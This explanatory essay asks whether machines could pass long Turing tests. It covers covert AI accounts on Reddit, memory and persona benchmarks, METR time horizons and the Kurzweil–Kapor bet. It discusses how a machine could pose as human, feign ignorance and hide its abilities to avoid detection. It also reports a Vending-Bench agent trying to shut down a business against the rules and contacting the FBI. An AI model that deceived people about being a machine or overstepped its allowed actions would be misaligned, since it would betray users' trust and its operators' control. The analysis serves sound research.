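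The conversations could still be useful evidence. With the users' permission, researchers could give complete chat histories to skilled readers and ask them to mark the first message that no human friend would plausibly have sent. This would give a rough estimate of how the hazard changes over a year, without deceiving anyone. It would probably miss some failures, because readers can't ask the follow-up questions that would reveal them. It would also count some failures that a machine instructed to pass as human would have avoided, such as saying that it is an AI.

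### Many short contacts or one long relationship

A machine can stay undetected for months without any one person having talked to it for long.

| | Total length | Contact with one person | Was anyone looking for a machine? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week-long WhatsApp study | 7 days | At least 15 minutes a day | Not by design, though some participants had doubts | The researchers told the participants |
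| Reddit experiment | About 4 months | Usually one comment | Users had no warning | The researchers told the moderators |
| Companion chatbots | Months or years | Often many conversations | No, users already know | No verdict |

The Reddit archive holds 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads, so the accounts hardly ever commented twice in the same discussion. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments, so the archive is incomplete, but the missing comments are too few to change this pattern much. The median comment was 226 words long, so although the accounts wrote roughly 350,000 words in total, the person who started a thread usually received only a couple of hundred.

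Regular readers of the forum didn't see much more. The surviving accounts together posted about 10 to 15 times a day, out of about 7,000 posts on the whole forum. Someone who read 100 posts a day would have come across an AI account about once every six days, and the same AI account about once every ten weeks. The experiment was therefore close to a series of fresh tests. It showed that the system could write acceptable arguments on hundreds of subjects, but hardly tested whether it could remember anyone.

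Users could have made the test harder by reading an account's earlier comments. In 43% of the archived comments, the writer claimed a personal identity or experience, and an account that made many such claims over several months had many chances to contradict itself. Comparing notes with other users might also have helped. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit forum whose members examine suspicious media together, and its title suggests that groups may detect AI-generated media that individuals miss. However, the forum's members examined media rather than conversation, and they had gone there to look for AI.

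The WhatsApp study was much smaller but a better test of a single relationship. Each participant could notice if the machine forgot something from days earlier, and some did. A week is still too short to show whether a machine can keep up with someone's changing life, and the researchers say they could not test whether it would maintain a consistent persona for longer. Separately, researchers can directly measure how often current models forget.

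### The cases nobody hears about

A covert account becomes publicly known only if someone exposes it or its owner confesses. If a machine posed as a human for three years and then stopped posting, the public would not know it had succeeded. The lack of well-documented passes lasting years is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. This selection bias makes machines look easier to catch than they are.

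Selective reporting can also make covert AI accounts look harder to catch, because people whose accounts fail in the first week usually have nothing interesting to report. If the Zurich researchers had mentioned only the 13 accounts that survived, readers would not have known that most of the original 34 were hidden almost immediately. Kyle Law became the best-known agent at Ratliff's company, but according to a summary of Shell Game's *Winners Win* (2025), the other agents' LinkedIn profiles were flagged as bots.

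Nobody knows how many covert accounts there are or how many their owners abandon, so nobody can calculate from the known cases what proportion succeed. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by searching a complete archive instead of waiting for accounts to be exposed. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) did this with 38 million comments from 51 Reddit communities, estimating the likelihood that a machine wrote the text. Such detection software will miss machines that write exactly as people do, which are the most important ones here. It also can't easily distinguish an autonomous account from a person who pastes in a chatbot's answers.

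Even in Gressel and colleagues' study, 10 of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew before the end, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest. If people who found their partner a little artificial were more likely to lose interest, the remaining 22 would have been easier to fool than average.

### Disclosure rules and a test with consent

Companies can no longer legally run most covert tests of this kind on the public in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know by the start of the conversation that they are dealing with AI, with exceptions for cases where this is obvious and for some law enforcement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the rule to social media bots,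 AI companions and agents that deal with people on someone's behalf. *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that a recent amendment postponed only certain parts of Article 50, including the duty to mark AI output in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with that duty, according to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

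Scientists have more freedom because the Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. In the Commission's example, which is very close to a Turing test, researchers studying whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human need not disclose which it is. The exemption ends if anyone also uses the same system for something else, and it does not override research ethics or data protection law. The Commission's guidelines also don't bind courts. An experiment like the one on Reddit might qualify for the exemption and still be unethical and against the forum's rules.

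A long test can use judges who know they may be writing to a machine, and this makes it a better measure of what the machine can do. Each judge could agree to write for nine months to four strangers, any of whom might be a machine. The organisers would toss a coin to decide whether each correspondent was a human or a machine, so that a judge couldn't work out the last one by elimination. The human correspondents would also consent, and both they and the judges would earn a bonus for correct verdicts. Each month, the judges would privately record how likely they thought each correspondent was to be a machine. These records would show when suspicion began and how often judges came to suspect a human.

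Nine months is about how long a judge with 60% hourly accuracy would need at fifteen minutes a day, since the required 65 hours would take 260 days. Even this may be too short, because the hours in one relationship aren't independent.

Keeping the judges would be difficult. Gressel and colleagues lost 31% of their participants in a week, and at that rate only about 1% would remain after twelve weeks. Dropout would probably slow once the least committed had left, but the organisers would still need to pay people enough to finish and to report on everyone who started. They would also have to look after the participants, who might become attached to a correspondent over nine months. Gressel and colleagues kept their study to a week partly for this reason. They screened volunteers for distress, monitored the conversations daily, told everyone the truth at the end and let them delete their data.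 A longer test would need at least the same protections, including a way for judges to leave without explaining why to a correspondent.

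## Measurements of long memory and long tasks

A nine-month blind test is still only a proposal, but researchers have separately measured several abilities a machine would need to pass it. The machine would have to remember a shared history, keep a consistent character, learn from its correspondent and carry out plans over weeks. Memory has the most tests, and learning from a correspondent has the fewest.

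### Remembering a shared history

Most work on conversational memory builds on two tests from 2024. LoCoMo consists of questions about long invented conversations between two people. Its public release contains ten conversations, which average 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens (roughly 12,000 words) each, according to *AMA* (2026). LongMemEval consists of questions about a person's past chats with an AI assistant. In the version that *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) uses, each of about 500 questions comes with a chat history of around 115,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

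*MemOps* (2026) lists the abilities that LongMemEval covers: finding a fact, combining facts from several sessions, working out when things happened, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. A pen friend needs all of these. For example, if a correspondent moved to Cardiff in March, the pen friend should remember the move in June and not ask about the old neighbours as if they still lived next door.

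Scores on long-memory tests have risen quickly. Wu and colleagues, who created LongMemEval, found that commercial assistants lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to recall information across many sessions. In December 2025, Latimer, Boschi and colleagues reported scores of 91.4% on LongMemEval and 89.6% on LoCoMo in *Hindsight is 20/20*, using a system that stores facts, experiences and beliefs separately and looks them up.

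*Memanto* (2026) warns that these scores increasingly reflect how well the underlying model reasons, because newer models can read much more text at once. This matters to engineers comparing memory systems, but a judge in a Turing test has no reason to care which part of the machine remembers. Years of correspondence can also fit in the text a model reads at once. Ten years of monthly letters in both directions, at 500 words each, come to 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens, and some models could already read a million tokens at once in 2025. A conversation of 2,000 words a day would reach that limit in about a year, after which the machine would have to summarise or search its records.

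These tests are less informative about the memory a pen friend most needs. Only 56 of the 500 LongMemEval questions ask about something the assistant said, while the rest mostly concern what the user said. A machine posing as a person has to remember the details it invents about itself, such as a sister in Leeds. The tests also count every lapse as an error, although a person who could quote the fourth letter word for word when writing the ninetieth would be very strange. To pass for years, a machine would have to forget roughly as people do, perhaps forgetting the name of a friend's dentist but remembering a quarrel about the bill.

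Newer tests cover a wider range of conversations. *AgentMemBench* (2026) adds conversations about government services and chats between invented characters. According to *MemOps*, EverMemBench uses histories of about a million tokens that involve several people and groups. EverMemBench is the closest of these to a test with judges who compare notes, because the machine has to remember who told it what.

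### Keeping up a character

Early experiments suggested that models lose an assigned character quickly. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. In *DialogueForge*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models play the human user of a chatbot, and GPT-4o judged whether an AI had taken part. Every model's pass rate was lower in 12-turn conversations than in 6-turn ones, by between 6 percentage points (GPT-4o) and 46 (Llama-3.1-8B).

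In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested much longer conversations. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue off at ten points and asked the same questions after each, so that any change in the answers came from the preceding conversation. An AI judge rated how well the models kept to the character's knowledge and style, and whether they said anything out of character.

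All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on. The models' replies became more like those they give with no character to play, and by the end 41% fewer distinctive word patterns separated the two. The dialogues fitted easily within the amount of text each model could read, so lack of space doesn't explain the change. Larger models stayed in character better, though they still drifted.

Models also fell out of character faster when the user asked for recipes and travel plans than when the user interviewed the characters about themselves. A judge may therefore be more likely to make a machine reply like a helpful assistant by asking for a shortbread recipe than by asking about its childhood.

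Models can also drift away from their usual assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activity inside three models that had not been given a character to play, in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their assistant character when discussing code or writing, but moved well away from it in philosophical conversations and when a simulated user described emotional problems. A long friendship includes both practical and emotional conversations, so a machine could seem like a different character when the subject changes from a recipe to a bereavement. However, changes inside a model may not be noticeable in its writing.

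Some lapses come from the software around the model. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigated Paul, a personal assistant that operated continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and ran scheduled checks between conversations. In February 2026, Paul answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. The software had sent the model Paul's description only at the start of the session, though the model could still see the earlier conversation.

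None of 20 sessions failed when Fraile Navarro's software sent the description on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it sent the description once and then ran scheduled checks. Contradicting the agent, as the user had done in February, restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37. Of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered, only one still identified itself as Paul when asked who was speaking, whereas all 17 agents that kept the description did.

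This experiment shows a risk that short tests hardly touch. Over ten years, the makers of an AI pen friend would probably replace its software and model many times, and one faulty update could reveal to all its correspondents at once that it is a machine. The experiment doesn't show that models are incapable of keeping a character, since sending the description every time is an easy fix.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tests personas over much longer interactions, with 23 models and a coding session of 9,643 steps. But the character is a helpful programming assistant, which is close to how models behave anyway. None of these experiments tests whether a character can change believably as its life changes.

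### Learning from the other person

LongMemEval partly tests learning, with 78 questions about facts that have changed and 30 about preferences the user has revealed. It is fairly easy to record that a friend has become a vegetarian, but harder to learn from the friend's objection to an argument and not repeat the mistake in different words years later.

A direct way to test whether a machine learns from corrections would be to correct it several times over a few months, then give it a new situation where it could easily make the same mistake. A machine that had only saved the corrections might repeat them perfectly when asked and still get the new case wrong. Language models don't usually change permanently after each conversation, so one acting as a pen friend would have to learn through its notes or by rereading old letters. That may be enough for it to avoid repeating mistakes, but a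 test of stored facts can't show whether it is.

### Running a business for months

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can pursue a goal through a long series of simple decisions. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the money. Each run involves more than 20 million tokens, far more than the agent can read at once, so it keeps notes.

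Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. But it sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that went wrong. Agents forgot orders or assumed that deliveries had arrived early, and they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow, and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

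The failures didn't tend to start when the agent's working memory filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that memory limits caused them. In a Turing test, one such breakdown would probably make the machine fail, even if it had conversed convincingly for years.

Later models did better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a second version of the test, which lasts a simulated year. But a simulated year takes far less time to run than a real one, and the simulated customers and suppliers don't form a lasting opinion of the agent. Success therefore shows that an agent can keep to a plan, but is much weaker evidence that it can maintain a relationship.

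In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects spanning several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, made poor choices about what to focus on. The next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, did substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

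### Defining general AI by time

The researcher Richard Ngo proposed a way to describe AI capability by duration in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a *t*-AGI (artificial general intelligence) if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as answering questions about a short passage. A one-day AGI would also have to write insightful essays and negotiate business deals, and a one-month AGI would have to carry out medium-term plans, such as founding a start-up.

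Passing a two-hour Turing test doesn't make a machine a two-hour AGI. The time *t* limits only the human expert, and the AI may finish much sooner, while the length of a Turing test limits the judge. A two-hour test includes a two-hour task only if the judge sets one. A judge who spends the two hours asking short questions learns almost nothing about whether the machine could work on a single difficult problem for that long.

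### METR's time horizons

METR turned the idea of measuring AI by human time into numbers, for a narrower range of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task, *t*, is the geometric mean of their successful times. If METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
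2. An AI agent attempts each task, usually six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of *t*.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's *time horizon*. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR also reports the length at which it is 80%.

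The figures for the first four models below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The fifth comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). For the last, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 4 minutes | 2 to 8 minutes |
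| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | Not given |

Faisal gives a current doubling time of about 3.6 months. In January, METR estimated 131 days, or a little over four months, for models since 2023.

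The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

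Long horizons are especially hard to measure. Of the 228 tasks METR was using in January, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November, and the new task set includes much longer tasks.

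Multiplying the length of a task by ten doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Turing tests may also have a range of lengths over which difficulty hardly rises. If five-minute and fifteen-minute tests are almost equally hard for a machine, passing both is little evidence that it could pass a five-hour test.

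### How often the agent has to succeed

A 50% chance of success is a low standard for someone who wants to rely on an AI, and lower still for a machine trying to avoid detection. Ord's constant-hazard model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, gives a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into a stricter one. The horizon for a success rate *q* is

T(q) = T(50%) × ln(1/q) / ln 2

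If an AI's hazard (its failure rate at each moment of a task) is constant, the task length it can complete 80% of the time is about a third of its 50% horizon, and the length it can complete 99% of the time is about one seventieth. Ord now prefers a model in which the hazard falls as the task goes on (*k* = 0.6). In that model, the 80% and 99% horizons are much shorter relative to the 50% horizon, because more of the failures happen early in the task.

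The next table applies both models to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant hazard | Horizon with a falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

So an agent that completes half of all week-long tasks may be 99% reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. The last row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

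Both models describe averages over many tasks, but tasks of the same length don't all carry the same risk of failure. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The comparison with detection isn't exact, because people forgive many mistakes in conversation, while a failed programming task stays failed. The volunteers who exchanged WhatsApp messages with a machine for a week accepted that it was forgetful. Someone trying to detect a machine would be less forgiving, but would also have to allow for human mistakes. To keep passing, a machine must therefore make very few mistakes that people don't make, and perhaps a fair number that they do.

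### Messier work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. AI does worse on tasks that lack these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the November update that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

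*Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents perform in OpenAI's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without human help the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running models efficiently. The 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of around three hours, less than a tenth of the work-week horizon that results on METR's tasks suggest.

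Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger at 80% success. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale for the best models in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The ratio of 133 partly reflects a comparison between different models. It falls to 33 when Naam compares OpenAI's figure with an estimate for the same model. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. If a fifth of requests are too vague to complete or need a password the agent doesn't have, no agent will reach 80% at any task length. Naam is probably right that horizons on tidy tasks overstate what AI can do in an ordinary job, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

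The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators do all the marking, comparing the AI's work with the professional's and deciding whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

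The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The projects have a median length of 11.5 hours, and GPT-6 Astra fails on nearly four in five of them, although its METR horizon is about a week. The projects involve much more visual design than METR's tasks, which probably explains part of the difference. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work.

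### How these measures compare with a sustained pass

All these measures overlap with a sustained pass, but each leaves out something that a ten-year correspondence would include.

| Measure | What the machine has to do | What a sustained pass would add |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | Answer questions about a long chat history | Remembering its own invented life, and forgetting as people do |
| *Persistent Personas?* | Keep playing a character for over 100 rounds | Changing believably over the years |
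| *Vending-Bench* | Keep to a business plan for simulated months | Dealing with the same real person throughout |
| METR's time horizons | Finish a well-defined technical task | Building on shared history, with no clear definition of success |
| *Remote Labor Index* | Produce work as good as a professional's | Making a human impression |

METR's measure, the one most often quoted in discussions of AI progress, deliberately excludes the accumulated knowledge that makes a long relationship difficult to imitate. The people whose times set the human baseline are skilled but new to the task, like someone in the first week of a job. METR warns that an experienced employee who already knows the project could do more in the same time. A friend of ten years is like that experienced employee, because almost every letter relies on something only the two correspondents know.

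METR also says that solving 1,000 one-hour problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could divide them up. A machine that writes to 1,000 strangers differs in the same way from one that writes 1,000 letters to a single friend. METR's longest tasks resemble the letters to a friend in one respect, because each step depends on what the agent learned from the last. An agent that can debug a complicated system for a week has at least shown that it can keep track of a situation as it changes.

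Progress on long tasks may not carry over to long relationships. Newsroom America's article explains that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answer immediately. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear. A ten-year Turing test produces a single verdict at the end, which would be almost useless for training.

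Developers could use quicker substitutes, such as asking a judge after each conversation whether it seemed human. Models also learn to imitate people directly from human writing, without a reward. But that writing probably contains few complete records of a friendship, with every letter from both sides and the events in between. AI might therefore not pass a sustained Turing test until well after it can do most month-long technical projects.

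### Imitation and ability come apart

According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet models have needed a persona prompt to seem like ordinary people, and that prompt doesn't improve their mathematics.

Failing a Turing test is poor evidence that a machine lacks ability. A machine may fail because it is too capable, for example if it answers a casual question about prime numbers with a new theorem or explains tax law too clearly. It may also fail because its makers trained it to be polite or to admit that it is an AI. A failure is evidence about capability only if we know what the judge noticed. Forgetting the correspondent's divorce, for example, would reveal a weakness that matters for many jobs.

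Passing is also limited as evidence, because a machine only has to match the human it is competing with. Most people can't prove theorems, design bridges or diagnose rare diseases, so a machine playing an average person can say it doesn't know how, and that answer will make it more convincing. If it kept this up for ten years, we would learn that it could remember, adapt and hold an ordinary conversation about nearly anything, but not whether it had any professional skill.

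Imitating an average person takes some ability of its own, because the machine has to model what people typically don't know and feign that ignorance consistently over years. Someone who couldn't calculate a percentage in March, for example, shouldn't correct a friend's mortgage figures in May unless they have learned how since. Hiding expert knowledge may be difficult, but it is a different skill from using it.

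The organisers could bring the two closer together by choosing different humans. Suppose the human witnesses are structural engineers, and the judges, also engineers, send both the human and machine witnesses real problems every month. To stay indistinguishable, a machine would have to do an engineer's written work and appear to live an engineer's life. It would also have to work at a believable speed, take holidays and occasionally make mistakes. An employer who only wanted a bridge design would not need the delays, holidays or mistakes, and would get the design faster from a machine without them, even though that machine would fail the test.

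## Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 and the bet on it

The inventor Ray Kurzweil agrees that a machine must hide some of its abilities to pass a Turing test, but treats a valid pass as proof of human-level intelligence. Since 1999 he has predicted that a machine will pass the test by 2029. In 2002 he bet on this prediction against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that give each judge two hours with each witness.

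### How the date settled on 2029

In *Passing the Turing Test*, an excerpt from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil initially expected reports of disputed passes to begin in the first decade of the 21st century. He thought that sometime between 2020 and 2070, no reasonable person familiar with the field would still doubt that computers could pass.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil gave 2029 as the year computers would pass the Turing test. His 2005 book, quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, has them passing "by the end of the 2020s", and he kept the 2029 date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). That June he said in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that it would probably happen sooner, but he saw no reason to change his prediction. He again expected AGI by 2029 in a March 2025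 talk, included in a collection of transcripts titled *Ray Kurzweil*. In January 2026 he put 2029 at the late end of a three- or four-year range of opinion about when AGI would arrive.

The 1990 range was for general agreement that computers can pass, while the 2029 date is for a machine actually passing. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that a machine would pass long before most people agreed that one had, so he could be right about 2029 even if experts are still arguing in 2035 about whether one has passed.

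Kurzweil's date was once much earlier than experts expected. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) recalled that AI experts at a Stanford conference after his 1999 book thought it would take hundreds of years for a machine to pass, if one ever did. In later interviews he gave their typical estimate as a hundred years. By his account, estimates in a 2006 poll at Dartmouth College were 25 to 50 years.

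### The argument from cheaper computing

Kurzweil bases the date on a chart of how many calculations per second a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, the chart is roughly a straight line from 1939 onwards, even though engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He says the number now doubles about every sixteen months. He told Science Friday he had estimated that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second and that the trend would reach this in 2029.

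He gave a figure of 135 billion calculations per second per dollar for recent hardware. Reaching a trillion would take a little under three more doublings, or about four years. The chart ends in 2023, so the trend would reach a trillion around 2027, close to his date.

But the machine needn't be limited to one dollar's worth of hardware. Hardware costing $1,000 would have reached a trillion calculations per second ten doublings, or about 13 years, earlier. Kurzweil reports that in 2023 a single Google Cloud virtual machine could carry out about 26 quintillion operations per second, or 26 million times his estimate. Even if his estimate was 10,000 times too low, that machine had far more than enough computing power. The chart alone is therefore not enough to predict a particular year, because most of what was missing must have been software.

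Kurzweil expected the software to come largely from studying the brain, because scanning tools were also improving exponentially. Language models came instead from training neural networks on human writing. Kurzweil reasonably answers that researchers had thought of neural networks with many layers by the 1960s, but couldn't make good use of them until computing became cheap enough. Its price fell by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016. Cheaper computing probably explains much of why AI improved when it did, but it is a weaker reason to expect human-level AI in 2029 rather than 2024 or 2040.

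### Why he equates a pass with human-level AI

Kurzweil thinks a machine can't pass a valid test without mastering language and common sense as well as humans have, because judges in such a test can ask about anything. He adds that it would have to seem less intelligent than it is, because solving any maths problem instantly would reveal that it is a machine. It would also have to defend an invented life story, which is harder than telling the truth. He concludes that by the time a machine passes, it will be far better than the best humans in most fields.

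The first step, Dennett's argument for a short test with good questions, is reasonable if the judges are good. The conclusion is much stronger than the test can support, because a judge can't see abilities that the machine is hiding.

Kurzweil's definition of human-level AI widens this gap. In an October 2024 interview in *Ray Kurzweil*, he agreed that he meant AI at least as good as any human at anything, not just a typical one. But his bet compares the computer with three people, who could all be bad at chemistry.

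### The rules of the bet

In *Bet 1* (2002), Kapor and Kurzweil bet $20,000 on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, with Kapor predicting that none will. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets the deadline at the end of that year. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone, and together they choose a third member. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, picks someone with a middle-ground position. The committee writes the detailed procedures, but the judges' votes decide whether the computer passes. Each trial works as follows:

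1. The committee appoints three judges and three human witnesses, known as foils. The judges must not know the foils, either personally or by reputation.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message, for two hours each. This takes 8 hours per judge and 24 hours in total, of which the computer is present for 6.
3. All four candidates try to seem human, and any of them may make up a life story.
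4. Each judge says whether each candidate is a human or a machine.
5. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

The computer passes only if at least two of the three judges call it human and its median rank equals or exceeds the median ranks of at least two foils.

Suppose the judges give these ranks, and each decides that the lowest-ranked candidate is the machine:

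| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Judges 1 and 2 think Cara is the machine, so the computer has fooled two judges. Its median rank equals Ben's and exceeds Cara's, so it passes. If Judge 1 had put Ben third and the computer second, Ben's median would have risen to 3 and the computer would have failed despite fooling the same two judges.

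With only three judges, luck strongly affects the result. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't fix how many the computer must pass. The next table shows how much this matters, assuming that judges rank independently and always call their lowest-ranked candidate the machine. The first computer in the table is indistinguishable from the foils, so each judge ranks it last a quarter of the time. Each judge ranks the second computer last half the time, and otherwise gives it one of the other ranks at random.

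| The computer passes | Indistinguishable computer | Computer that each judge catches half the time |
|---|---|---|
| A single trial | 56% | 30% |
| At least one of three trials | 92% | 66% |
| At least two of three | 59% | 22% |
| All three | 18% | 3% |

If one success is enough, a computer that judges can often recognise will probably win the bet for Kurzweil. If the computer has to pass every trial, even a perfect imitator will probably lose it. Requiring two successes out of three better distinguishes a perfect imitator from a recognisable computer, but ideally the committee would use more judges. The rules may not allow this, because they permit changes only to fix an inconsistency, unfairness, a conflict with Turing's intent or a procedure that won't work.

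Another rule that could help the computer requires the judges to be humans whose intelligence is not enhanced by machines, including external computers. Read literally, this stops them from using detection software, which did far better than the human interrogators on Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

### Kapor's case and Kurzweil's reply

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that a computer has no body, senses or feelings, so it can't have the experiences that people talk about, and a smart judge would expose it by asking about them. Kurzweil was relying on machines that learned from scanned books. Kapor thought that people learn mainly by doing things and never put most of what they learn this way into words, so a machine that had read an entire library would still lack this tacit knowledge.

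In *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, Kurzweil (2002) called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and learn by dealing with people and observing human interaction over the web. He agreed that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning, but expected researchers to work out how emotion works in the brain. On consciousness, he pointed out that the test measures only performance.

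Kurzweil and Kapor both seem to have overestimated how much a machine would need a body to pass. Models without bodies have passed short tests, and questions about human experiences did little to expose them. But Kapor had in mind a judge "bent on exposing" the machine, not one making small talk. Two hours of detailed questions about pulling off a wet jumper or carrying a sleeping child might still reveal gaps in a model's answers.

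Emotion has turned out to be easier for machines to imitate than Kapor expected. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Cameron Jones says that models given the right prompts can match people's tone, directness, humour and fallibility. That doesn't show that a model feels anything, but Kurzweil was right that only performance counts on this point. He was wrong about the method, since the models learned to write about emotion without anyone first explaining how it works in the brain.

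Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge has a problem that Kurzweil didn't mention. The judges see only text, so the human foils can't show them knowledge that people can't put into words. If such knowledge indirectly affects what people write, it has also affected the writing that models learn from. That leaves knowledge that people could put into words but rarely do. A judge could ask about it, and could cover more of it in a longer interview.

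### Claims that Kurzweil expected and rejected

In 1990, Kurzweil wrote a fictional news story about the first program to pass the test. In it, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky complains that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus demands to be the judge. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", would debunk early claims that a program had passed.

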